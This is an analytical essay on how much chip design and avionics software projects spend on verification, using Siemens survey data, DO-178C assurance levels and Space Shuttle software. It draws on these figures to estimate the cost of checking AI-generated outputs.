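# The cost of checking: what chip and avionics verification suggest about budgets for AI oversight

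## What verification is and why it can cost more than design

Verification means checking that a product, such as a design or a program, meets its specification, which states what the product should do. In chip design, verification takes up roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry by a company that sells verification tools. Makers of safety-critical aircraft software often spend as much on checking a program as on writing it, and sometimes several times more. Both fields have dealt with this for decades. AI systems now raise a similar problem elsewhere, because they produce code, designs and analyses quickly and cheaply, and someone still has to check whether the results are right.

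### The basic terms

Verification is related to validation, which means checking that the specification describes what people need. In its guidance for systems engineers, NASA sums up verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" Suppose a brake controller follows its specification exactly, but the specification omits wet runways. The controller passes verification but fails validation, and further checking against the same specification will not reveal the omission.

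The checking ratio is the effort or money a project spends on checking, divided by what it spends on building. This ratio depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The developers of SQLite, a database engine that runs inside other programs, counted about 155,800 lines of code in their May 2023 version and 590 times as many lines of test code and scripts. This does not mean they spent 590 hours on testing for each hour of programming. One of the main test suites has about seven times as many lines as the program, and much of the rest is probably bulk material, since another suite replays 7.2 million database queries and compares SQLite's answers with those of rival engines.

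An escape is an error that passes every check and reaches use. Oversight means all the work of checking AI outputs and behaviour, whether people or machines do it. In AI governance, "verification" can also mean establishing the properties of a system that somebody else controls, as when one party wants to show another that its system behaves as promised. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* separates this sense from the engineering one. Verification in this sense raises problems of access and trust that a company checking its own chip does not face.

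### From written design to chip, and from requirement to certificate

Engineers start from a specification and describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language such as Verilog. This description specifies which values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. A program called a logic synthesis tool turns the text into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other tools place the gates and route the wires, producing a geometric pattern for every layer of material. Engineers check the design throughout this process. They simulate the written description before synthesis, confirm afterwards that the gates still compute what it described, and test the layout against the factory's manufacturing rules. They then release the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out, and the factory uses it to make the photomasks that print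 the circuit onto silicon. Nobody can edit the design after tape-out, so a serious fault means a respin, another manufacturing run with a corrected version.

To certify avionics software, safety engineers first work out what would happen if a given aircraft function failed, and they assign the software behind it an assurance level, from A for the gravest harm down to E. Developers then refine the system requirements into software requirements, then source code, and finally the executable code that the aircraft's computer runs, showing at each step that the new layer complies with the one above it. The governing standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011 and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as one way to satisfy its rules. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who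 uses the standard plans the work, meets every objective for the assigned level, keeps the evidence and submits specified parts of it to the certification office.

The standard does little to explain its requirements. In work for NASA, Holloway tried to reconstruct the missing argument in *Making the Implicit Explicit* and found an unstated assumption that justified confidence in the software's correctness is enough for confidence that the software will not contribute to unsafe conditions. This holds only if safety engineers, working outside the standard, have already included the right requirements. So even the most demanding verification regime in software depends on validation done elsewhere.

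### One answer and all cases

Verification costs this high are surprising because, for many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. A sudoku can take an hour to fill in, but checking it takes only one look along each row, column and box. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may be out of reach, yet anyone given the factors can multiply them and compare. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly, and P for the problems it can also solve quickly. Bonato (2018), a mathematician who uses sudoku to explain the distinction, notes that everything in P is also in NP, because whoever finds an answer has also checked it. Most computer scientists believe that NP is the larger class, which would mean that some answers are easier to check than to find.

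But NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The saying's examples come from that class, so they are no reason to expect easy checks elsewhere.

Checking a design for a chip or a program is different from checking a filled-in sudoku. To say that a multiplier circuit M is correct is to claim that M(a, b) = a × b for every a and b it can accept. A million correct products don't prove this claim, though a single wrong one refutes it. A bug is still easier to check than to find. If a colleague reports that the multiplier fails on a certain pair of numbers, anyone can feed in that pair and look. It is expensive to show that no such pair exists.

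A multiplier with two 64-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, several hundred billion times the age of the universe. With 32-bit inputs, testing every pair at the same speed would take about 585 years. Doubling the input width makes the circuit perhaps four times as large, if the designer uses the schoolbook method, but makes the exhaustive test take 18 billion billion times as long.

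Random sampling is unlikely to find a very rare fault. If the fault affects a single pair of numbers, a year of random tests at that speed has about one chance in 10²² of hitting it. At the company Centaur, engineers checking a processor's addition and subtraction unit found an error that appeared, at one level of precision, for exactly one pair of numbers. Simulation would practically never have found it, but they were using formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every input. The computer checks one proof instead of every case, much as one checks a completed sudoku, though somebody must first find the proof and write a specification exact enough to prove anything about. Ordinary testing works as well as it does because most faults affect far more inputs than this one did, and because engineers aim their tests at zeros, the largest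 values and other spots where arithmetic tends to go wrong.

Computability theory supplies a more extreme example. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as a single line that prints a word, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. This slightly overstates the difficulty in practice, because a customer can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. Engineers accept style rules for this reason. But simpler programs can be slower or use more power, so a designer who needs speed or low power consumption will be tempted to give up the simplicity that made checking possible.

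### Why the cases outgrow the design

The multiplier is still a mild example because it has no memory and its output depends only on its two current inputs. Most chips and programs store values, so the same input can give different outputs depending on what came before. The checker therefore has to consider the possible combinations of stored values, called states. A design with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states. A single kilobyte, which is 8,192 bits, allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶, and a second kilobyte squares that number. The design may never enter most of these states, but the checker has to find out which ones it can enter. Tests also become longer, because each one needs a sequence of inputs to bring the design into the state where the fault shows.

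When the parts of a design interact, the number of combined states can grow very quickly. Tripakis (2019), in the university lecture *State explosion*, starts with ten processes that run side by side with ten states each, which gives ten billion combined states. Doubling the states per process to twenty raises the total to over ten trillion, while doubling the number of processes to twenty raises it to 10²⁰. Either change doubles the number of states in a part-by-part description, from 100 to 200, but adding processes produces about ten million times as many combinations as enlarging them. A design made of many simple parts can therefore be harder to check than one made of a few complicated parts.

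Chip engineers see this when a product fails even though every part passed its checks. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a block can be correct, communication between blocks can follow its protocol, formal proofs can succeed and software can start up on an emulated chip, yet the finished product can still fail when firmware, power management and real workloads come together. Different teams may have checked those pieces separately, and sometimes nobody wrote down the assumption that breaks. The company infers this pattern from several survey results that moved together, which is only suggestive evidence about causes.

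The cost of checking grows more slowly than the number of states, or nobody could afford to build a modern chip. Engineers split designs into pieces, reuse parts with a good record and treat inputs that should behave alike as one case. They also mix methods. NASA lists analysis, demonstration, inspection and testing, and calls testing the most resource-intensive of the four, since it yields data only at discrete points for each requirement. Even with these savings, a chip team never reaches a natural end to the work and has to decide when to stop, with nearly all cases untried.

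### Which AI outputs are cheap to check

AI outputs vary widely in how hard they are to check. Some can be checked quickly and conclusively, such as the factors of a number, an arrangement of hexagons whose outer size a program can measure, or a mathematical proof in a form that a proof checker can read. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), makes much the same point, that a system can practise over and over where a computer can score each attempt automatically. If they are right, AI becomes good soonest at the work that is easiest to check, and early experience with it will make oversight look easier than it later turns out to be.

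A layperson who clicks through a website for an afternoon can see that some pages load and some buttons respond, but can't establish that the site never leaks a private message or loses data under heavy load, because that claim covers all cases. Wei's observation that a site like Instagram takes a team years to write, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works, therefore needs care.

Other outputs, including legal briefs and safety analyses, need an expert to read them. Wei estimates that for some data-processing programs, understanding and checking someone else's code takes as long as writing it from scratch, and that checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Errors in prose are easy to miss because a fluent text with one false premise reads much like a sound one.

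Other outputs can't be verified until later. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Forecasts, business strategies and many scientific hypotheses present the same difficulty. Adding reviewers will not shorten the wait, because the evidence does not exist yet.

Preparation can move a task from one of these groups to another. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests saves a code reviewer much of the reading. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, which is worthwhile when many answers will go through the same check. With chips and aircraft parts, the cost of verification is spread over the copies made afterward. NASA verifies a design once, however many units it then builds. But an AI system that writes a thousand different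 programs has produced a thousand designs, and checking one carefully provides little evidence about the next.

### The bill for checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this imbalance. They argue that the first widely adopted AI products clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the results in seconds. In their model, as AI systems take on longer and riskier work, the cost to automate a task falls exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while the cost to verify the result stays tied to human time and to the delay before feedback arrives. Where a task is cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, they expect competition to push firms into using the output unchecked. The model is theoretical and depends heavily on the premise that human time will continue to determine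 the cost of verification. Chip designers have been automating parts of verification for decades, so their record is a fair test of that premise.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours to build and 100 to check. If AI cuts the building to 10 hours and the checking stays the same, the checking ratio rises from 1 to 10, but the total falls only from 200 hours to 110. Even if building took no time, the total would fall only by half. If the firm responds by building ten times as many things, it faces 1,000 hours of checking. Unless it finds a cheaper way to check, it must either pay for those hours or check less and accept more escapes.

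## How much chip projects spend on verification

The main public evidence on the ratio of checking to building in chip design is a series of surveys that Siemens EDA and its predecessor, Mentor Graphics, have commissioned since 2007. Wilson Research Group has run them since 2010. Engineers answer anonymously about their own projects, so nobody can compare the answers with a firm's timesheets or accounts. On average, they report that verification takes about half of project time. The surveys' staffing figures imply a higher ratio, nearly three hours of checking for every hour of building.

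### Who answers and who pays

Of the 604 participants in 2026, 320 worked on IC/ASIC chips, whose circuits are permanently fixed at the factory, and 284 worked on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can reprogram after manufacture. The questions cover the share of project time spent on verification, the peak number of engineers, how those engineers divide their hours, whether the project ran late and how many manufacturing runs it needed. The figures below are for IC/ASIC projects unless otherwise noted.

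Siemens benefits from alarming results because firms that spend heavily on checking may want tools that save labour, and firms whose chips keep failing may want more tools. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reports that when the company launched its verification product Questa One, one of its managers called the fall in first-silicon success a very big problem and then promised a fivefold gain in productivity. Siemens also writes the survey questions and analyses the answers, according to Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* on the company's training website.

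The company has taken precautions against bias, which its chief scientist for verification, Harry Foster, describes in *Trends in Functional Verification*. For the 2016 survey it combined eight independent lists of engineers and left out its own sales customers. Each invitation carried a single-use code, and the analysts discarded random answers, such as those of someone who chose "a" for every question. Foster also disclosed that a single list dominated the 2010 responses and that its members worked on unusually advanced projects, so he left that year out of some of the trends. But until 2022 the lists included the members of Verification Academy, according to its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, so the survey still drew on people who had signed up for Siemens's training.

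Foster asks engineers about time and headcount rather than asking directly how much effort verification takes. In Siemens' *Part 5*, a 2013 post, he explained that almost every article on the subject began by asserting that verification takes 70% of a project's effort. Nobody had a credible source for that number, and he expected engineers to repeat it if asked directly. In Siemens' *Part 6* (2013), after reviewing the answers, he still found the effort difficult to quantify. By 2025 he was less cautious, and wrote in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that 60–70% of engineering effort "belongs in verification". That post recommends Siemens' tools, and the word "belongs" makes the claim as much advice as measurement.

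### Time and staff

Verification took 53% of project time on average in 2018, according to *Part 8* of Siemens' results for that year. The share had barely changed since 2012, which Siemens called remarkable because designs had become larger and more complex. Siemens reported an average of 56% for 2020 and roughly half for 2026, when the figure also covered FPGA projects.

Projects vary widely around these averages, with some spending less than a fifth of their time on verification and others more than four fifths. Those at the low end typically assemble already verified blocks, as Siemens' *Part 8* for 2020 explains, while those at the high end often contain many newly designed ones. The share of time a project spends on verification therefore depends heavily on how much of its design is new, and its size alone is a poor guide.

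Headcount changed more than time did. *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020), a set of slides on the 2020 survey, reports that the average peak number of verification engineers on a project rose from 4.8 in 2007 to 11.4 in 2020, or about 6.8% a year. The number of designers rose from 7.8 to 10.3 over the same period. Siemens gives the growth in designers as about 3% a year, although the two endpoints imply closer to 2%. Almost all of the increase in verification staff came before 2014, at 12.6% a year, and Siemens took it as one sign that the industry had underestimated the work. After 2014 the numbers levelled off at about one verification engineer per designer.

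Siemens says that five verification engineers per designer is not unusual in some parts of the industry, such as processors. Foster said in a later talk that he was starting to see similar ratios in automotive chips, according to SemiWiki, a chip-industry website.

Larger designs need more people, but not in proportion to their size. In 2020, projects with fewer than a million logic gates had on average 5.1 designers and 4.7 verification engineers at their peak. Projects with more than 80 million gates had 16.3 designers and 17.6 verification engineers. The larger designs had at least 80 times as many gates but less than four times as many verification engineers, and the ratio of designers to verification engineers hardly changed.

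Counting only verification engineers understates the work, because designers also do verification. They spent 47% of their time on it in 2020 and 49% in 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 8* for 2022. The figure was between 46% and 53% in every survey from 2007 to 2022.

Verification engineers spend more time on debugging, which means tracing failures to their causes and getting them fixed, than on any other task. Debugging took 39% of their time in 2016, 44% in 2018, 41% in 2020 and 47% in the 2022 survey. In 2020, creating tests and running simulations took 24%, building the test environment 19% and planning 13%. Siemens warns that debugging time varies so much between projects that managers struggle to plan for it from past experience.

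Much of the cost of checking therefore depends on how many mistakes designers make. Foster has made this argument, drawing on the quality-control pioneer W. Edwards Deming, who held that a manufacturer cannot inspect quality into a product. By the industry's rule of thumb, new code contains 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines in any language, so a designer who can describe the same circuit in 100 lines of a higher-level language instead of 1,000 should introduce about a tenth as many bugs. Similarly, a more accurate AI model reduces the hours reviewers spend tracing and fixing errors, even if they still have to check all of its output.

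### An effective checking ratio

Siemens does not publish a ratio of checking to building that includes the designers' own checking, so the ratios below are estimates from its averages. Suppose a project has D designers and V verification engineers, and the designers spend a fraction f of their time on verification. The hours of checking are proportional to V + fD and the hours of building to (1 − f)D. With equal numbers of designers and verification engineers and f = 0.47, the ratio is (1 + 0.47) / 0.53, or about 2.8 to 1. With five verification engineers per designer, it is (5 + 0.47) / 0.53, or about 10 to 1.

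Applying the same formula to the average headcounts in each survey gives the last column of this table. Where two Siemens publications give different figures for the same year, the table shows both.

| Survey | Project time on verification | Designers at peak | Verification engineers at peak | Designers' time on verification | Estimated checking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 46% or 49% | 7.8 | 4.8 | 46% | 2.0 |
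| 2012 | 56% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 53% | 3.2 |
| 2016 | 54% or 55% | 10.5 | 11.6 | 47% | 3.0 |
| 2018 | 53% | 10.5 | 11.0 | 46% | 2.8 |
| 2020 | 56% | 10.3 | 11.4 | 47% | 3.0 |

The ratio rose sharply between 2007 and 2012 and has been roughly flat since. A different firm, Far West Research, ran the 2007 survey, so some of the early rise may come from a different mix of respondents.

At a ratio of 2.8 to 1, checking takes about 74% of these engineers' hours. So the old 70% claim may have been about right for labour, though the people who repeated it had no evidence.

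Several assumptions could change the estimate substantially. It is based on peak headcount, with everyone counted as working on the project for the same length of time. If ten designers work for 18 months and ten verification engineers join for the last 12, the ratio falls to about 2.1 to 1. The 10 to 1 figure depends on designers still spending 47% of their time checking when there are five verification engineers for each of them. If they spend only 20%, the ratio is 6.5 to 1.

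How debugging is classified matters even more. If fixing bugs counted as building, the 41% of verification engineers' time spent on debugging could move from checking to building. With equal headcounts, the ratio of checking to building would then be (0.59 + 0.47) / (0.53 + 0.41), or only about 1.1 to 1. Moving all of that time goes too far, because tracing a failure is mostly investigation and the fault is sometimes in the test. Still, anyone comparing checking ratios between fields should first find out whether each field counts repairs as checking or building.

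### Why time, people and money give different ratios

Spending half of project time on verification suggests a 1 to 1 ratio of verification to design, and spending 56% suggests about 1.3 to 1. Both ratios are well below the estimate from headcount because shares of time don't reflect how many people were working. If ten engineers design a chip for ten months and twenty engineers then verify it for ten months, verification takes half of the time but two thirds of the labour. In practice the two activities overlap, so respondents have to decide how to divide the months when both were under way.

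The checking ratio is lower still when measured by spending. International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy, estimated that developing a fairly large chip on 2nm technology, one of the newest generations of manufacturing, costs $725 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, about $314 million of this was for software and $154 million for verification. Verification is 21% of the total, or 37% excluding software, which implies a checking ratio of 0.6 to 1. Chip budgets also pay for licences and prototypes as well as engineers' hours, and the designers' own checking may be counted under another heading.

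IBS does not sell verification tools, so its figures are more independent than the survey's. In 2018 it put the cost of a 5nm chip at $542.2 million, but Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* objected that if this were true, only two or three such chips would be in production. The Semiconductor Industry Association also gives a cost of $542 million for a 5nm chip, against about $30 million for a 65nm chip in 2006. The two 5nm figures match so closely that the association probably took its number from IBS rather than making an independent estimate.

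Labour is probably the most useful of these measures for AI oversight, because skilled reviewers are the scarce resource. A budget of half the project's calendar time doesn't specify how many reviewers will work on it.

### What a respin costs

A respin requires a full set of new photomasks, or only a few if the correction changes only some layers. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the price of a full set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for the 90nm to 45nm generations, more than $1 million at 28nm, more than $10 million at 7nm and up to about $40 million at 3nm. The 3nm figure is about a quarter of what IBS allots to verifying a 2nm chip.

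The delay from a respin can cost more than the new masks. Foster wrote in 2025 that a single respin on the most advanced technology can wipe out an entire product cycle. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* puts the cost of a three-month delay at billions of dollars in the race to bring new computing hardware to market. These losses are for very large products in fast-moving markets, and the maker of a simple sensor chip would lose far less. Mask prices are therefore a lower bound on the full cost of a respin, which depends mainly on the sales lost during the delay.

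Some firms nevertheless plan for respins. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another seller of design tools, said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. According to the article, large companies that design chips for their own use often budget for a respin. A first manufactured chip runs real software far faster than any simulation can, so testing on one can make sense for a rich firm in a hurry, even though it is expensive.

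### First-silicon success has fallen

For many years about 30% of respondents reported that their chip reached production without a respin. The figure was 32% in 2020, 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024. It fell to 5% in 2026, according to Foster in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*. That is about 16 people if all 320 IC/ASIC participants answered the question. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a drop this large between two random samples of the same population, but the surveys did not use such samples.

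Siemens changed how it finds survey respondents in 2024. It had previously recruited from industry lists, but switched to a company that supplies survey participants, who had to show relevant experience to take part. The new method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who may remember more failures than an engineer who verified one block. Siemens says that results from before and after the change are not equivalent. Its accounts of the change conflict, however, since the report on the 2024 survey describes a sample drawn from acquired industry lists, as in earlier years.

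The fall from 24% to 14% therefore combines any real change with a change in who answered. The falls from 32% to 24% and from 14% to 5% were each measured with a single method, so they are better evidence that something got worse.

Even when the survey method stays the same, changes in who responds can shift the averages. Engineers in India made up 24% of participants in 2020 and 11% in 2024, according to Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*. In 2018 the share of chips that contained a processor appeared to fall from 73% to 66%. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* traced this to an influx of respondents who worked on very small chips, and the share did not change significantly among designs of more than a million gates. The 2026 survey had an especially large number of participants from processor and AI accelerator projects, which are among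 the hardest to verify. The survey also counts respondents rather than chips, so a response about a small sensor carries as much weight as one about a huge processor.

Foster says the data do not support any single explanation for the decline, such as a shortage of verification engineers, poor methods, schedule pressure, larger designs or too little automation. He puts more weight on failures that arise between separately checked parts. This explanation is plausible, but it also suits a company that sells tools for verifying whole systems.

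Others in the industry blame how firms organise the work. Matt Graham of Cadence, a competitor of Siemens, said that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, said that his staff find unhandled error cases in the first two or three weeks of a project because the designers had run out of time. Foster has also pointed to carmakers and internet companies that now design their own chips and underestimate verification at first. If Graham is right, chip firms have already faced a version of what AI may bring elsewhere, with output rising several times over while the number of checkers stays nearly fixed.

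More verification before manufacture would not prevent every respin. In the 2022 survey, only about half of the failures came from errors in logic or function, and many of the rest involved analog circuits. So first-silicon success is a rough measure of how well functional verification works. It also depends on how willing a firm is to manufacture an unfinished design.

### Why the share stayed near half

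Verification's share of project time changed little from 2012 to 2020, although designs grew and tools improved. One reason is that teams reuse proven blocks, which saves much of the design work and much of the checking. They still have to check the new blocks and the connections between all the blocks.

Better tools also made both design and verification cheaper. An industry roadmap estimated that a consumer chip that cost about $40 million to design in 2011 would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances in design technology between 1993 and 2009. The estimate can't be tested against a real project, and it appears in Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost*, a column that promotes Cadence's tools. Such savings do help to explain why verification's share stayed stable, since the share doesn't change when design and verification become cheaper at the same rate. Newer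 tools have not yet visibly changed this balance. In 2026, 82.8% of participants used AI or machine learning in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had it broadly integrated, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*.

Schedules probably also affect how much projects spend on verification. A manager who knows that verification took half of the last project will plan for half of the next one, and engineers will fill the time available, since they never run out of untried cases. Engineers answering the 2020 survey could choose from several reasons for ending verification, including that the schedule called for it and verification seemed to be in order, and that the plan called for it "regardless of status". However, schedules are not rigid, since about two thirds of projects ran late in most of the surveys up to 2020, and 75% did in 2024.

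This record counts partly against the premise that the cost of verification stays tied to human time. Reuse and automation let a fairly small team check a very large design, so human hours per gate fell a great deal. But the effort needed for building fell at a similar pace. With AI, the two may not fall together, because building could come to take almost no effort while checking improves slowly. Verification's share of project effort, which looks constant at one half in the chip surveys, would then not be a guide to its future share.

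The surveys record how much checking firms chose to do, given their deadlines, the engineers they could hire and the price of a respin, not how much checking chips need. A firm that can afford four respins may rationally check less before the first one. But firms that face mask bills in the tens of millions have strong reasons to check thoroughly. The industry spent nearly three hours on checking for every hour of building in 2020, and about two thirds of respondents still needed at least one respin.

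## How avionics software ties checking effort to the harm a failure would do

A chip company sets its own checking budget and bears most of the loss if it checks too little. When avionics software fails, passengers may bear the loss, so regulators expect more checking where a failure would do more harm. DO-178C, the standard most makers follow, lists objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with the software requirements. The assurance level determines how many of these objectives apply, but the standard doesn't set a budget in hours or money.

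### From a possible failure to a level

Software in a flight control computer usually gets level A, because its failure could destroy the aircraft. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
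| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Of the 71 objectives at level A, 43 concern verification. Seven apply to the high-level requirements, 13 to the low-level requirements and the architecture, nine to the source code and its integration, and five to tests of the finished program. The remaining nine concern the testing itself, including whether the test procedures are correct and whether the tests exercised enough of the code. The standard for code coverage also becomes stricter at higher levels, up to modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level A.

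The number of objectives rises by 36 from level D to level C and hardly changes from B to A. Above level C, the standard mainly adds requirements for independent checkers, meaning people who did not develop the item under review. The number of objectives that need an independent checker rises from 8 at level C to 33 at level A. Other published tables give slightly lower counts for independence but show the same pattern.

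A maker also has to keep evidence for each objective, including test cases, test results, coverage analyses and review reports for the requirements, design and code. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that this evidence has to demonstrate the property the maker claims and pass review by someone other than the person who produced it.

The grading rests largely on expert judgement. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), the committee that wrote DO-178C wanted to update the previous edition, DO-178B, "without raising the bar". The committee's sponsors believed that the old edition already struck an appropriate balance between effort and confidence. The committee planned to write a rationale for every objective early enough to help settle debates about the text, but finished it too late. So the standard reflects what experienced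 engineers thought was worth the effort, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how many faults each objective catches.

### One requirement from text to trace record

In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) applied the level B process to software that steers a drone away from other aircraft. One of their 16 high-level requirements covered choosing a manoeuvre when the software detects a collision threat. Its first draft didn't specify when the manoeuvre should start, and a neighbouring requirement didn't specify which of several threats to handle first.

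The team translated the requirements into Alloy, a language for logical models, and used its analyser to search for counterexamples. The analyser found a case in which the software identified a threat but no manoeuvre followed. The team rewrote the requirement to demand a manoeuvre for every detected threat unless a more urgent one overrides it, and added two requirements to spell out the conditions. A second search found no counterexample. This was weaker than a full proof because the analyser tried only small cases, with at most five objects of each kind. The analyser reported that the assertion "may be valid". A reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then used a checklist to assess their accuracy, consistency, verifiability and links to the system requirements.

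In the design phase, the team wrote 32 low-level requirements, which describe what each function does with its inputs. They used Alloy again to check that these implied the high-level requirement about manoeuvres. They modelled the architecture in another tool, SPIN, to check that a detected threat eventually leads to a manoeuvre command. SPIN reported no violations, but it never reached some states of the model, and the team investigated these as possible gaps.

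A code generator turned the team's diagrams into C, and programmers hand-wrote the code that joins the subsystems. An analysis tool checked the code against MISRA C, a set of rules for safer C programs, and found violations that took several rounds to remove. The tools also generated tests from the requirements, ran them and measured how much of the code the tests exercised.

A trace record links each system requirement to its high-level requirements, their low-level requirements, the C functions and the tests. Engineers can follow the links down to check that every requirement has code and tests, or up to check that every piece of code has a requirement. Code with no requirement counts as a defect in certification even if it works correctly, because nobody can explain what it is for.

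In this example the fault was in an English sentence, and the team caught it before anyone had written code. Catching faults this early is the best argument for putting so much effort into requirements. But each link in the record makes later changes more work, since anyone who edits the manoeuvre requirement must revisit everything below it. A commercial project would also have to complete the integration phase, which the team did not.

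### What each level costs

Public figures on the cost of each level are scarce, and the two best-known sets disagree. A study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, reported that industry experience with DO-178B was 3 to 12 lines of code per day at level A, 8 to 20 at level B, 15 to 40 at level C and 25 to 64 at level D. By these figures, a line of level A code takes roughly five to eight times as much work as a line of level D code. Other cost models in the same study gave less pessimistic estimates.

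*DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, by the certification consultant Hilderman, gives much smaller differences. It puts level D only 15% above medium-quality financial or consumer software and level C 35% above level D. The table compares the two accounts one step at a time, with the Eurocontrol ratios calculated from the two ends of each range.

| Step | Added objectives | Added objectives with independence | Work per line, Eurocontrol study | Cost, Hilderman |
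|---|---|---|---|---|
| D to C | 36 | 3 | 1.6 to 1.7 times | 35% more |
| C to B | 7 | 13 | 1.9 to 2.0 times | less than the 50–70% one might expect |
| B to A | 2 | 12 | 1.7 to 2.7 times | "quite minor" |

Hilderman's numbers are also hard to reconcile. If level D costs 15% more than ordinary software, and level C costs 35% more than level D, then level C costs about 55% more than ordinary software. But the same paper says that DO-178C raises initial engineering costs by 25% to 40%.

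The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. Hilderman compares the cost of level D with what companies spend when they already plan, review and test their work in an orderly way, so the standard adds little for them. A company with looser habits would pay more. But the baseline doesn't affect the added cost of going from level B to level A, where the two accounts differ most.

A more likely explanation is that lines per day also depend on how hard the software is. Level A software includes flight controls, which would probably take longer per line under any standard. The Eurocontrol figures include all of that difference in the effect of the level, whereas Hilderman tries to estimate only what the standard adds.

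The cost of meeting a level also depends on the team's experience. Hilderman argues that level B costs little more than level C because tests written from detailed requirements already exercise 80% to 90% of the branches in the code. This assumes a team with good requirements and suitable tools. Teams differ so much that, in the Eurocontrol ranges, the most productive level A teams wrote more lines per day than the least productive level B teams.

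Hilderman also has a commercial interest in the answer. The paper advertises training as a way to reduce the cost of compliance, and companies are more likely to enter the avionics market and hire consultants if they think certification is affordable. The paper draws on work with more than 250 projects, but readers can't check its percentages against any of them.

A comparison of two level A projects suggests that the way a team works can matter as much as the level. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, compared a project that worked in short cycles with one that finished each phase before starting the next. The project with short cycles needed 76% less total effort per requirement and had less than half the defect density. With only one project on each side, the people or the product could also explain the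 difference, and Umer designed the process being evaluated. Umer also reports that verification effort increased because each cycle repeated some of the checks. If so, the checking ratio rose while total effort per requirement fell, so a high ratio can be a sign that building took little effort.

None of these figures gives a checking ratio directly, because higher levels also make software more expensive to build, since developers have to write detailed requirements and keep records. The figures do support the weaker claim that software for the most dangerous functions costs more per line, possibly anywhere from tens of percent more to several times as much.

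### Space Shuttle software and redundant computers

NASA's Space Shuttle had its own certification process, but it is an example of what very careful software cost. A committee of the US National Academies reported that developing and assuring the flight software cost about $100 million a year in the early 1990s. *Statistical Software Engineering* (National Research Council, 1996) puts the main flight program at about 420,000 lines, so NASA was spending roughly $240 a year per line. Some of that money went on another 1.4 million lines that built, tested and simulated the flight software. This support code needed the same quality because a faulty test program could hide a fault in the flight program.

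Independent verification and validation, which NASA planned to eliminate by October 1992, accounted for only $3.2 million of the $100 million. Checking as a whole took more than that 3% of the budget, because the contractor, IBM, inspected its own work at every step, and NASA spent six to nine months checking each release between delivery and flight. A company would similarly undercount its AI oversight if it included the salaries of its review team but left out the hours that everyone else spends checking AI output.

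When IBM's engineers found a fault, they removed it and looked for its root cause. They corrected the weakness in their process that had let it through and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. Each fault took a lot of work to handle, but finding one could prevent or expose several more. The approach worked partly because the program lasted for decades and the process stayed under close control.

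The defect record was very good, though not perfect. When the National Research Council described the program, the backup system had never had to take over in flight. But *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) later documented errors in the main program that had put crews at risk, and this work led NASA to include flight software in the Shuttle's formal risk assessment. A single defect rate would not describe the program well. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) found that some standard defect measures did not apply to the software, which NASA had released in 22 versions by 1999, each mixing new code with code that had already flown many times.

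The Shuttle used redundant computers as well as careful programming. Four computers ran the main program at the same time and compared their work every three or four milliseconds, and the system could drop a failed computer immediately. This protected the crew against a broken computer but not against a programming error, because all four ran identical software and would have made the same mistake. To guard against programming errors, NASA had a backup system with software written by a different contractor. *Computers in Spaceflight*, a NASA history, records that managing the redundancy became a large problem in itself.

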